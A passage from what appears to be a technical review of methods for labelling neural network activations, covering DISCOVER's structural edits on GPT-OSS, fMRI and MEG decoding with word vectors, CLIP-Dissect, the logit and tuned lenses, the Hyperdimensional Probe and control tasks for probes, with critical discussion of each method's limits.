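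For language models, they began with the period at the end of a sentence, where a model could store a summary of everything before it. They trained a separate small network to reconstruct the sentence from the period's activation, then gave that network the rebuilt activation in place of the real one. This worked well in all seven models they studied. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the network reconstructed complicated sentences better from the rebuilt activation (96%) than from the real one (71%).

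McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the real activations follow the symbolic structure imperfectly and that DISCOVER removes the noise. That seems plausible, but DISCOVER builds its version from the words of the sentence, so the extra information may come from those words and not from the activation. The small network is also separate from the language model, so its results can show that the structure is present at the period, but not that the language model uses it.

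McCoy and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS itself on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. At every layer, they replaced the model's activations for the variable parts of the input with codes from the equation, then let the model produce its answer. With the best role scheme, its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

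They then edited the activations by subtracting the code for one filler in its role and adding another, which changes every number in the vector by a precise amount. For the input −2 + 3 × −4, replacing the code for 3 with the code for 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved a word or phrase to a new role. For example, moving "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists" should make the model respond as if the economists were polite. When the task was to put the sentence into the present tense, moving an adjective worked in 98% of cases and moving a prepositional phrase in 89%. The average over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

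These edits are much better evidence for a label than the word lists for the Tensor Product Recurrent Network. They reach the fifth level on the scale of Shi and colleagues, because changing the code changes the behavior as the label predicts. They also partly meet the sixth, because the fit never used the outcome of an edit. When McCoy and colleagues changed only the activations of the word concerned, a new filler still took effect almost as well, but a new role did not. The model therefore seems to spread information about structure over many words.

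The model could still store "polite, describing the object" as a single unit with its own vector, unrelated to the one for "polite, describing the subject". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out of the fit, such as the letter C in third position, and tested whether the equation predicted their codes. If the combinations were unrelated units, the equation could do no better than guess which leftover item goes in which leftover place, which succeeds one time in six when three combinations are new. DISCOVER did clearly better than guessing for nearly all the networks when several combinations were new. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and one type of small network on interleaving.

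### How much of the match the analyst supplies

McCoy and colleagues specify the roles in advance, rather than having DISCOVER find them, and choose tasks whose inputs have a known structure. Within each word's activation, the scheme that worked best for GPT-OSS gives every earlier word a role that combines the grammatical positions of both words, such as "subject noun, as stored at the object's adjective". This scheme had more roles than any competing scheme in five of the six tasks, but McCoy and colleagues present evidence that the extra roles are not why it worked best.

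A successful fit also doesn't show that the network makes all the distinctions in the scheme. Bidirectional roles can fit a network that only counts from the left, because the fitted vectors don't have to depend on the position from the right. McCoy and colleagues accept this, since they aim to show only that some structure of this kind is present. They also note that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of their equation, so we can't tell from a good fit whether a network binds its symbols Gayler's way, Plate's way or some other way.

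On the other hand, the results sometimes go against the analyst's expectations. Grammatical roles are the natural choice for sentences, but at the period they fitted worse than word positions, so the summary there seems to record mainly word order. In two of the sentence tasks, however, edits that respected grammar worked well, and edits that respected only word order mostly failed. If the match came entirely from the analyst, the same kind of role should have done better in both cases.

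ROLE learns the roles from the network, so the analyst does less to find them, but the roles have no names. Somebody then has to look at the words in each role and think of a description, as Palangi and colleagues did with their determiners and predicates. DISCOVER has names from the start, but only for distinctions that somebody thought to test.

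## Matching image networks and brain scans to word vectors

Word vectors supply far more names than an analyst could list for DISCOVER, because every word in a large vocabulary already has a vector. Researchers first used word statistics this way on the human brain's code.

### Predicting brain scans from word counts

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. A scan is therefore a long list of numbers without names, much like an activation. Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, scanned nine people while they looked at 60 concrete nouns, each with a picture. The nouns came from 12 categories, such as animals, tools and vegetables, with five in each. Each person saw each item six times, and the researchers averaged the six scans to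 reduce noise.

Their word vectors were very simple. They chose 25 verbs of perception and action, such as "eat", "push" and "ride", and counted how often each noun occurs with each verb in a trillion words of text. They then scaled each noun's 25 counts to a vector of length 1. "Celery", for example, has 0.84 for "eat". The predicted activity of voxel v for the word w is a weighted sum,

y_v = Σ c_vi f_i(w),

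where f_i(w) is the word's number for verb i and c_vi is a weight learned from the scans. This is a linear association map that runs from the words to the code instead of the other way. The weights for a single verb also make up a brain image of their own. The image for "eat" was strong in an area that other researchers had linked to taste, and the one for "push" in an area linked to planning movements.

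To test the model, Mitchell and colleagues trained it on 58 nouns and had it predict the scans for the other two. They then checked whether the predictions were closer to the real scans when matched correctly or when swapped. Over all 1,770 pairs of nouns, the correct match was closer 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The nine people's scores ranged from 68% to 85%.

The choice of verbs mattered. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced them with 115 sets of 25 randomly chosen words, the average accuracy was 60% and the best set reached 68%. The verbs did less well on new scans of 11 people. *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation* reports 66.6% accuracy for them and 80.1% for a model based on factors found in brain data.

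### The 2 vs. 2 test

Mitchell and colleagues' procedure is now called the 2 vs. 2 test. They held out only two items at a time because they had so few, as *Mapping Brains with Language Models* (2023), a survey, explains, and later researchers kept the habit. *Modeling Task Effects on Meaning Representation in the Brain* (2020) defines the test with distances. If p₁ and p₂ are the predictions for two held-out items and v₁ and v₂ are the true vectors, the pair counts as correct when

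d(p₁, v₁) + d(p₂, v₂) < d(p₁, v₂) + d(p₂, v₁).

The vectors can be scans or word vectors, depending on the direction of the map. In this invented example, a map turns scans into word vectors of two numbers, and the distance is 1 minus the cosine.

| Prediction | Distance to "celery" (1, 0) | Distance to "airplane" (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| From the celery scan: (0.60, 0.80) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| From the airplane scan: (0.28, 0.96) | 0.72 | 0.04 |

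The right pairing has a total distance of 0.40 + 0.04 = 0.44, and the wrong one has 0.20 + 0.72 = 0.92, so the pair counts as correct. But both predictions are closer to "airplane" than to "celery", so naming each scan after the nearest word would mislabel the celery scan as "airplane".

This can happen because the test only compares differences. If all the vectors have length 1, the inequality is the same as (p₁ − p₂) · (v₁ − v₂) > 0. The difference between the two predictions only has to point within 90 degrees of the difference between the two word vectors, so the predictions themselves can be far off.

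Mitchell and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they gave the model the scan for a held-out noun and had it rank 1,001 candidate words. On average, the right word ranked at the 72nd percentile, where chance is the 50th, so about 280 words fitted the scan better.

### What a good score can hide

Suppose there are 60 items, 30 animals and 30 vehicles, and a map that distinguishes animals from vehicles but not one animal from another or one vehicle from another. Of the 1,770 possible pairs, 900 consist of an animal and a vehicle, and the map gets all of these right. On the other 870 its results are at chance, so it gets about 435 right. Its total score is about 1,335 out of 1,770, or 75%, where chance is 50%. This score doesn't show that the map can identify individual words, because it would pick the right name for an item only one time in 30.

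The nouns in the fMRI study also fall into large groups. Four of the 12 categories (animals, insects, vegetables and body parts) are natural, and the other eight are man-made. A map that detected only this difference would score 73%, not far below the actual 77%. A map that detected all 12 categories but no differences within them would score 97%, since only 120 of the 1,770 pairs come from the same category.

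Mitchell and colleagues tested the model on pairs from the same category, such as celery and corn. Its accuracy averaged 62%, so it picks up some differences within categories, though not many. They also retrained it without any nouns from the categories of the two test words. It still scored 70%, so it had not just memorized a typical scan for each category. But it may have relied on a broad distinction such as natural versus man-made, which it could learn from the remaining categories.

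People who look at a drawing of celery see its shape as well as think about food, and things that people eat may also look alike. The number for "eat" could therefore partly predict the brain's response to shape. The activity in the taste area counts against this explanation, but nobody in the experiment changed the brain's code to test the effect, so the labels remain correlations.

### The same test on image classifiers

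Dharmaretnam and Fyshe (2018), in *The Emergence of Semantics in Neural Network Representations of Visual Information*, applied the 2 vs. 2 test, earlier used on brain scans, to three image-classifying networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and Inception V3. All three had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe picked the 166 classes that had a vector in each of four sets of word vectors, and ran five photographs of each class through the networks.

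They described each concept by how it relates to the others, rather than fitting a map from activations to word vectors. For each concept in a pair, such as banana and motorcycle, they correlated its activation with the activations for the 164 remaining concepts, which gives a list of 164 numbers. They made another such list from the word vectors. The two lists can be compared directly because they have the same length and order, even though the activations and the word vectors don't. The pair counts as correct if the activation lists correlate better with the word-vector lists for the same concepts than with those lists swapped. Moschella and colleagues later used the same idea with their anchor words.

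This method has no weights to fit, so it can't succeed just by having enough of them. But it can label a new activation only if the names of the other concepts are already known.

The score rose with depth in all three networks, with occasional dips. It reached 94% at the last layer of VGG16, 93% at the last layer of ResNet50, and 90% in Inception V3 a few layers before the end. A supplement by Dharmaretnam and Fyshe shows that in VGG16, the correlation between matching lists grew from layer to layer, while the correlation between mismatched lists stayed about the same. Even the first layer, which detects little more than edges and colors, scored above chance. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe suggest this is because man-made objects have more straight lines than natural ones.

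The class labels contain no information about which classes are alike. Devereux, Clarke and Tyler (2018), in *Integrated deep visual and semantic attractor neural networks predict fMRI pattern-information*, point out that the labels for banana, tangerine and motorcycle are all equally different from one another. The networks must therefore have learned from the photographs that bananas resemble tangerines. This makes the agreement with text more impressive, since the photographs and the text are independent sources. It also means that the agreement may reflect similar looks, which often go along with similar meaning, rather than meaning itself.

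A score of 94% also doesn't require much detail. A code that only sorted the 166 concepts into eight equal groups would score 94% too. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe report no separate score for pairs from the same category, so it is hard to know how closely the networks and the word vectors match on finer differences.

### Correct classes in the middle layers

Dharmaretnam and Fyshe then looked at photographs that VGG16 had misclassified. They kept the 36 images whose true and predicted classes both had word vectors. For each image, they compared the activation's list of correlations with the lists for the two words, and counted a success if the activation's list was closer to the true class's list.

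In two of the middle layers, the activations were closer to the true class significantly more often than chance (p = 0.048). The difference had disappeared by the last layer. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe conclude that, for at least some of these images, the network contains the information needed for the right answer but the classification layer doesn't use it.

If so, the information is present but not used, and labeling the middle layer "banana" would be true of the image but misleading about what the network goes on to do. The evidence is weak, because it comes from 36 images and one network, and the p-value of 0.048 is only just below the usual limit of 0.05. With more than a dozen layers, one or two could pass that limit by chance. A better test would be to strengthen the signal for the true class in those layers and check whether the network then gives the right answer.

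### A shared space for images and words

In the studies so far, images and words had separate codes, which researchers compared afterward. CLIP, a model from 2021, learns both codes together. It has one network for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training on batches of captioned images raises the cosine between each image's vector and that of its own caption, and lowers the cosine between each image's vector and those of the other captions in the batch. After training, the vector for a photograph of a dog lies close to the vector for "a dog", so anyone can label a new image by comparing its vector with those of candidate phrases, without fitting an association map.

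CLIP's vectors are only directly comparable with each other, so it can't read another network's activations. But both networks can look at the same images. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use this to name single units in image networks, in three steps:

1. CLIP scores every image in a large collection against every word in a list. The result is a table with a row for each image and a column for each word.
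2. The network under study processes the same images, and the researchers record how strongly the unit responds to each one.
3. They compare the unit's responses with every column of the table. The word whose column fits best becomes the unit's label.

If a unit responds strongly to the images that CLIP scores highly for "dog", and weakly to the rest, its label is "dog". Cosine similarity works poorly for comparing the unit's responses with CLIP's scores, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng got better results with a measure that focuses on the images that activate the unit strongly. It scores each word by how likely the word is for those images, minus a penalty for words that are likely for any image.

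Earlier methods needed much more human work. Network Dissection, from 2017, compares a unit's responses with images in which people have marked the objects pixel by pixel, so it can find only the concepts they marked. CLIP-Dissect needs no marked images and labelled all the units in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes.

The units in a classifier's last layer are useful for checking such labels because each one stands for a class with a known name. Of 267 such units in a network that recognizes places, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% and Network Dissection for 44%, using the same images and word list. Units in the middle of a network have no known names, so people judged the labels instead and found a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units.

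The choice of word list strongly affects how accurate the labels are. Oikarinen and Weng compared the labels for last-layer ImageNet units with the true class names, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The average was 0.53 when the labels came from a list of 20,000 common English words and 0.97 when they came from a list of the class names themselves. The second list always contains the right answer, but no list is guaranteed to contain it for a unit whose meaning is unknown.

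### Naming vision units in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has found problems with both the labels and the way people judged them. *CLIP-Dissect* mentioned that its labels are sometimes too abstract. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) confirmed this by repeating the method on 100 random resamplings of the images. The labels that recurred included "fostering" and "bibliographic", which are strange things for an image network to detect.

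Most studies had asked people whether a label fits the images that activate a unit most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, argue that a label can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs. The label "animal" fits all of its top images, although most pictures of animals leave the unit inactive. They therefore measure the correlation between the label and the unit's responses over all images, including those that activate it weakly. Paying people to rate all the images would have cost about $108,000. They reduced this to $720 by showing raters mainly the most informative images and allowing for raters' mistakes.

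Linear Explanations, a method that describes a unit by a weighted sum such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, produced the best labels in their comparison. It did better than newer methods in which a large language model writes a description, possibly because a weighted sum can show that a unit responds to several things and how strongly it responds to each.

The 2026 methods mostly try to remove the fixed word list or to test a label before accepting it. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to propose free-form descriptions, and also uses an image generator. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes a concept and then checks whether it activates the unit. Its labels were better than those of CLIP-Dissect and several other methods on two standard networks. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) adds contrasting examples and extends the approach from single units to features that a separate network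 extracts from CLIP's activations.

This kind of check is an improvement because it would catch the label "animal" on a dog unit. But it tests only what activates the unit. A label that passes may still leave open what later layers do with the unit's output, if anything.

### Decoding language from the brain in 2025 and 2026

The brain studies have also moved from counts of 25 verbs to the activations of language models. In 2025, *High-level visual representations in the human brain* described a model that predicts brain activity from any sentence, such as "A hamburger with fries". Comparing its predictions for sentences about people, places and food reproduced contrasts found in earlier brain studies.

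Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, went in the other direction, from scans to text. Six people watched short videos in an fMRI scanner, and Horikawa fitted a linear map from their brain activity to the features that a language model computes from captions of the videos. For a new video, the map predicts features from the brain activity, and a search then looks for text with similar features. The search starts from a meaningless placeholder. In each of 100 rounds, a second language model suggests changes to the text, and the search keeps the versions whose features are closest to those decoded from the brain.

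The resulting descriptions picked out the right video from 100 about half the time, where chance is 1%. When people only recalled the videos, accuracy reached nearly 40% for the best participants. The decoded features also fitted the original descriptions better than almost any rearrangement of the same words, which suggests that the scans contain some information about who did what to whom. But the videos showed mostly ordinary scenes, so Horikawa can't rule out that the method favors typical events and would struggle with unusual ones, such as a man biting a dog. Horikawa calls the output an interpretation rather than a pure readout of the brain, since the language models and the captions also shape it.

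fMRI is too slow to separate the words of normal speech. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head, is fast enough. An influential method from 2025, described in *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings*, takes a three-second stretch of the recording from the start of each word. A network turns all the stretches in a sentence into word vectors together, and the nearest vocabulary word to each vector is the answer.

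Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, found that most of its success had nothing to do with the brain. Words follow one another so quickly that neighboring stretches share about 90% of their data. The network can work out how far one stretch is shifted against the next, and so how long each word lasted. Since "the" is usually short, that is a useful clue. Jayalath and Parker Jones compared several inputs, with 50 common words as the possible answers:

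| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real recordings, whole sentence together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal with the same overlaps | 22.0% |
| Only the time between words | 22.9% |
| Real recordings, each word separately | 9.5% |
| Artificial signals without overlaps | 5.8% |

The method matched codes to word vectors and often got the right word, but it would have done about equally well with no brain activity in the data. Only a control without brain activity could have revealed this. The timing clue works just as well on new sentences, so a 2 vs. 2 test on held-out sentences would not have exposed the problem.

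Decoding each word separately removes the clue, so the network has to use the recording. Jayalath and Parker Jones then combined the answers from several recordings of the same word and used a language model to favor plausible sentences. The system got 65.6% of words wrong with one recording per word and 36.6% wrong with five. The vocabulary was 92 words, and the system was given each word's start time. For full sentences of heard speech, *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) gives 88% as the best word error rate previously reported.

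Word vectors may not be the best targets. Yang and Duan (2026), in *Technical Report on RUNE*, noticed that some words got informative scores but always ranked below the same competing words. They kept the features from the brain unchanged and trained a new rule for choosing the word. This improved the results, so the features contained information that the old rule had missed. Their full system put the right word in its top 10 of 50 candidates 64% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

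Other systems decode sentences that people type rather than hear. Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, recorded nine people for 10 hours each while they typed, and decoded their sentences with 39% of words wrong. An earlier version of the system got 29% of characters wrong. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, reports that the volunteers were healthy touch typists, and that sensors outside the head can pick up the brain's commands to the fingers. Such a system may therefore be partly decoding which key a finger is about to press rather than what the word means.

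These percentages are risky to compare. In their survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing among candidates, recovering the meaning and transcribing the exact words need different tests, even though all three produce text. For instance, Horikawa's descriptions can be right about a video without containing any word the person was thinking.

### What word vectors miss

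People rarely write that a banana is yellow or has a peel, because their readers know it. Word vectors therefore capture such facts only weakly, although those facts matter a great deal for recognizing a banana. Instead of word vectors, Devereux and colleagues used lists of the properties that people name when asked to describe an object. They trained a network to produce these properties from the late activations of an image classifier, and compared both networks with brain scans of 16 people naming pictures.

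The classifier's layers matched the early visual areas of the brain best. The final stages of the property network best matched the perirhinal cortex, which helps people tell similar objects apart. Horikawa found something similar with videos. Features from a video-recognition network predicted activity in the early visual areas better than caption features did, but caption features were the better predictors in higher areas. Text is therefore a poor source of labels for the parts of a code closest to the image.

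Word vectors also leave out differences among the things a word names. A map that perfectly sends every photograph of a car to the vector for "car" gives the same result for a red car and a blue one, seen from the front or from the side. It discards color and angle, even if the network uses them. Dharmaretnam and Fyshe's test has the same limitation, because it measures how much of the similarity between words also occurs in the activations, not how much of the activations the words cover. A network could score 100% even if most of the variation in its code had no label.

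Training on captions helps, because a caption describes one particular photograph and may well mention that the car is red. But captions contain only what people choose to write down. Horikawa's annotators were told to describe what was visible, not how it made them feel, and the descriptions decoded from the brain hardly ever mentioned an emotion.

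## Reading a language model's state through its vocabulary or a codebook

An image classifier needs words from an outside source, but a language model already contains a table of words in its own code. To choose the next token (a word or a piece of one), the model multiplies its last activation by an output matrix, which holds one vector for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which an anonymous blogger introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to an activation from a middle layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

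### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The last activation in the residual stream is the middle one plus whatever the later layers add. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens as setting these additions to zero:

LogitLens(h) = Norm(h) W,

where Norm is the model's usual normalization and W is the output matrix. The arbitrary axes of the stream do no harm here, because the output matrix uses the same axes.

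The lens needs no new labels either, because training has given each token a vector. An ordinary probe needs a predefined set of labels for each kind of information, such as parts of speech or sentiment, as the research group Bau Lab points out in its teaching material.

On GPT-2, the lens works reasonably well, and its predictions get steadily closer to the final answer from layer to layer. It does worse on several later models. Belrose and colleagues got nothing interpretable out of GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. With BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. The lens also gives some tokens consistently more probability than the model's final output does. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average probabilities differ from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large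 Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

An invented two-number example, which ignores the normalization, shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose the output vector for "the" is (1, 0), the one for "peso" is (0, 1), and a middle activation is (2, 1). The lens gives "the" a score of 2 and "peso" a score of 1. If the later layers add about (−2, 1) to every activation, the last activation is about (0, 2), and the model answers "peso". The lens leaves out this constant shift, so it overrates "the" in every sentence.

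The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues learns the missing constant b for each layer. It also learns a matrix A, because a middle layer may store the same information in different directions from the last one:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b).

A and b are learned from examples, like an association map, but again nobody has to label the examples. Training adjusts A and b until the lens gives the same probabilities as the model's final output. Training doesn't use the correct next word, so if the model is about to make a mistake, a good tuned lens will show the mistake. A lens trained on correct answers might instead learn facts that the model hasn't learned.

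The tuned lens could still predict the model's answer from information that the model doesn't use. To check, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that affect the lens's output most and removed them from the model's activations. Removing them tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too, so the lens relies at least partly on information that the model uses.

Both lenses can describe a state only in tokens. Many tokens are fragments such as "pes", and a concept like "a country's currency" has no token at all. Both lenses are also biased toward what the model is about to write. After "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to", the state may well contain information about Mexico, Denmark and the pattern of the sentence, but the output matrix serves to pick the next token. The tuned lens does not correct this bias, because it is trained only to predict the model's output.

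### Replacing the vocabulary with a codebook

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, get around both limits by writing their own codebook. They start from analogies such as Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso. The pairs range from currencies and nationalities to word endings and arithmetic, and combining them gives 114,099 sentences made from 2,996 different concepts. Each concept gets a random vector of 4,096 entries, as in Gayler's scheme. The code for the Mexican sentence is

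y = sign(Denmark ⊙ krone + Mexico ⊙ peso).

This is a record like the one for France and Japan, except that the sign function turns the sums back into 1s and −1s.

The language model reads the sentence only up to the last colon, so it does not see "peso". Bronzini and colleagues take the activations at that colon from the upper half of the layers. Neighboring layers in that half have very similar activations (correlation about 0.9), so a clustering algorithm sorts the activations into five groups. The sum of the five group averages represents the whole state. For OLMo-2, this compresses 33 vectors of 5,120 numbers each into one vector. A network with 55 to 71 million parameters then learns to turn the compressed state into y.

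Bronzini and colleagues look for the answer by unbinding the network's output, for example with the vector for Mexico, and comparing the result with the codebook. They count a concept as found if its cosine with the result is above 0.1, which in 4,096 dimensions is more than six standard deviations above chance. Even a perfect output y would have a cosine of only about 0.5 with peso after unbinding, because the sign step discards information.

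The word to unbind with isn't specified in advance, so the method tries the words of the sentence and combinations of them. It picks the best candidate partly by checking whether the result matches the right answer, which would be impossible if the answer were unknown. This inflates the scores, but probably only slightly, since the best candidate was the obvious one (Mexico, in this example) in 80% of cases.

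### Results on six models

On held-out sentences, the cosine between the network's output and the correct code ranged from 0.86 for Pythia to 0.89 for Llama 3.1 across the six models. These values should be compared with a baseline of 0.50 rather than 0, because when Bronzini and colleagues scrambled the activations before training, the cosine was still 0.50, with 75% of the entries correct.

The way the codes are made probably explains this. The sum of two products is 2 in a quarter of the entries, −2 in another quarter, and 0 in the remaining half. If the sign step turns each 0 into −1, three quarters of the entries in every code are −1. A network that has learned nothing can then output −1 everywhere, get 75% of the entries right, and score a cosine of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Bronzini and colleagues found that the network's outputs collapsed to a nearly constant value of about −0.88. So 0.89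 is a good result, but it should be compared with a baseline of 0.50.

For the main experiment, they changed the wording to "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". This table shows how often the missing word was the model's first choice for the next token, and how often the logit lens and the probe found it:

| Model | Model's first choice | Logit lens | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 27% | 30% | 69% |
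| Pythia-1.4b | 37% | 41% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 35% | 47% | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 52% | 59% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 53% | 71% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 77% | 87% |
| Average | 35% | 54% | 83% |

The probe found no concepts in 12% of sentences on average, compared with nearly 30% for the logit lens. For the sentence "king is to queen as son is to", the lens returned none of the concepts in the analogy, while the probe returned both "son" and "daughter". OLMo-2 ranked a question mark first for the next token, "father" second and "daughter" 37th.

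On arithmetic analogies such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", the probe found nothing in 88% of cases with Llama 4 Scout and 91% with OLMo-2. Bronzini and colleagues interpret an empty result as a conceptually blank state in the language model, perhaps because number analogies are rare in training text. But 80 and 160 are both in the sentence, and the probe didn't find that pair either, so it seems at least as likely that the probe is bad at numbers. An empty result is ambiguous in any case, because a bound pair resembles neither of its parts. If the state contains 98 but the probe can't identify the number paired with it, there may be nothing to unbind.

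Bronzini and colleagues also tried the probe on SQuAD, the set of questions about Wikipedia passages that Palangi and colleagues used. The network learns to turn the beginning of a question into the sum of the concepts named so far, such as name + ship for "What was the name of the ship". This sum contains no bound pairs, so no unbinding is needed. The match was much weaker than before, with a cosine of 0.53 for Llama 3.1, compared with 0.24 for scrambled activations.

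Bronzini and colleagues then compared the concepts that the probe found before and after Llama 3.1 answered. After the answer, the concepts were less similar to those in the question, by 4.8% overall and by 8.0% when the answer was wrong. One question asked what laboratories try to produce hydrogen from. The right answer was "solar energy and water", but Llama wrote "water and heat". The probe found "hydrogen", "solar" and "water", among others, before the answer, but no longer found "hydrogen" afterward. They suggest that Llama makes errors because its state loses information about the question. However, the correlation between the quality of an answer and the share of question concepts left in the state was only 0.2, and hard questions could cause both the errors and the loss.

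### Where "peso" comes from

The probe's output contains "peso", but the word may come from the probe rather than from the language model's state. The probe is trained to output a code that includes "peso" for any sentence about Mexican money, even when the language model would have answered something else. The tuned lens instead learns to reproduce the model's answer, right or wrong. If the state encodes only that the last word was "Mexico" and that the sentence is about currencies, a probe that has memorized Mexico's currency can still output "peso".

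The probe had many chances to memorize. The 114,099 sentences have four places each and share 2,996 concepts, so the average concept occurs about 150 times. Bronzini and colleagues also added variants, for example by swapping the two words of a pair, and training went through the sentences 421 times on average. The held-out sentences don't rule out memorization, because they come from a random split and so mostly combine pairs the probe has already seen. The new wording of the main experiment doesn't rule it out either, because the pairs are the same as in training. It shows only that the probe can handle a different sentence and a state read at "to" instead of at a colon.

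Bronzini and colleagues ran two validation tests on the trained probe. It found the target in only 8.0% of cases when they fed it scrambled activations from Llama 3.1, and the rate was 9.9% when they probed for concepts unrelated to the sentence. These tests rule out a probe that produces the right answer whatever its input. But scrambling the activation destroys the information about Mexico along with any information about the peso, so a probe that had memorized the pair would also rarely find the target.

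A few of the errors do look like memorized pairs. The training data pairs Australia with Canberra, English or Australian, depending on the type of analogy, and the probe sometimes returned a partner from the wrong type. Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge that this reveals the influence of memorized associations, but note that it happened in only about 2% of cases. That figure includes only the cases where memorization led to a wrong answer, because a right answer reached the same way looks like a success.

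Most of what the probe finds in Llama 4 Scout was probably in the state already, rather than supplied by the probe, even though the model put the right word first in only 8% of cases and the probe found it in 87%. The model's first choice was a blank space in 76% of cases, apparently because of how it handles the format, and the right word was among its top five in half of them. The logit lens found the word in 77% of cases, and it can't have memorized the analogies because it was never trained on them.

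This argument is weaker for the other models. The gap between the probe and the logit lens is only 10 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, but 39 for GPT-2 and 42 for Llama 3.1. The answer may be in those states in a form that the output matrix can't read, which is the reason for building such a probe in the first place. Or the probe may be adding it. The same question arises for the sentences where the right word was not among Llama 4 Scout's top five, since the probe still found the word together with its partner in 70% of them. (The lens scores aren't perfectly clean either, because Bronzini and colleagues counted fragments like "pes" as a match for "peso".)

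Some evidence counts against pure memorization. The training data also included arithmetic pairs, but the probe hardly ever returned them, so being in the training data isn't enough. Memorization is still possible, because the probe can recall a pair only if the state identifies which one, and a state may identify the word "Mexico" much more clearly than one three-digit number among many.

A better test would leave the pair Mexico–peso out of training but keep both words in other pairs, such as Mexico–Mexican and Argentina–peso. Leaving out the words themselves would be unfair because, as Bronzini and colleagues acknowledge, the probe can't find a concept that was absent from its training. If the probe still found "peso" after "Mexico", it couldn't have done so by memorizing that pair, though it might have learned something general about currencies.

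The paper also reports other limits. It could not measure how well its precautions against memorization worked. The list of concepts is fixed in advance, so the probe can't report a concept that isn't on it. The map runs only from the model's state to the codebook, so nobody can use it to replace "peso" with "krone" in the state and see whether the model's answer changes. The labels therefore fall short of the fifth level on the scale of Shi and colleagues.

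Bronzini and colleagues made a first attempt at a two-way version, using languages instead of analogies. They removed the direction for the original language from the model's activations and added the direction for another. Given a French sentence about a place in Utah, the model then produced a Spanish continuation about a village on the Costa del Sol. The language changed as intended, but evidently the subject did too. They call these results preliminary.

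### Control tasks

A general way to check whether a probe is learning a task itself, rather than reading the answers from the model's state, is to train it on a control task that it can only learn itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) does this for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same 45 that the real task uses. A word keeps its tag wherever it occurs, so a probe can learn the tags, but only by memorizing them word by word. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

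| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the large one did almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe. It made no real difference, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did. A second task was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. One of the large probes did slightly better on the random version of this task than on the real one.

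Selectivity can also change conclusions about the model. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes it easier to memorize their tags.

By these standards, the Hyperdimensional Probe's design is worrying, because it has several layers of 4,096 units and relies on dropout. Bronzini and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang as the source of their two validation tests, but neither test involves training a probe on random answers. A real control task would give every key a random but fixed partner, so that Mexico always went with "violin", for example. A second network of the same size would then learn the codes for these pairs from the same activations. If it found "violin" nearly as often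 as the first network finds "peso", the 83% would be weak evidence about the language models, but it would be much more convincing if the second network mostly failed.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for being too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it only one tag, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that high accuracy on random tags is due to the probe alone. In its experiments, a very restricted kind of probe scored 74% on random tags, which suggests that the model's activations made the task easy.

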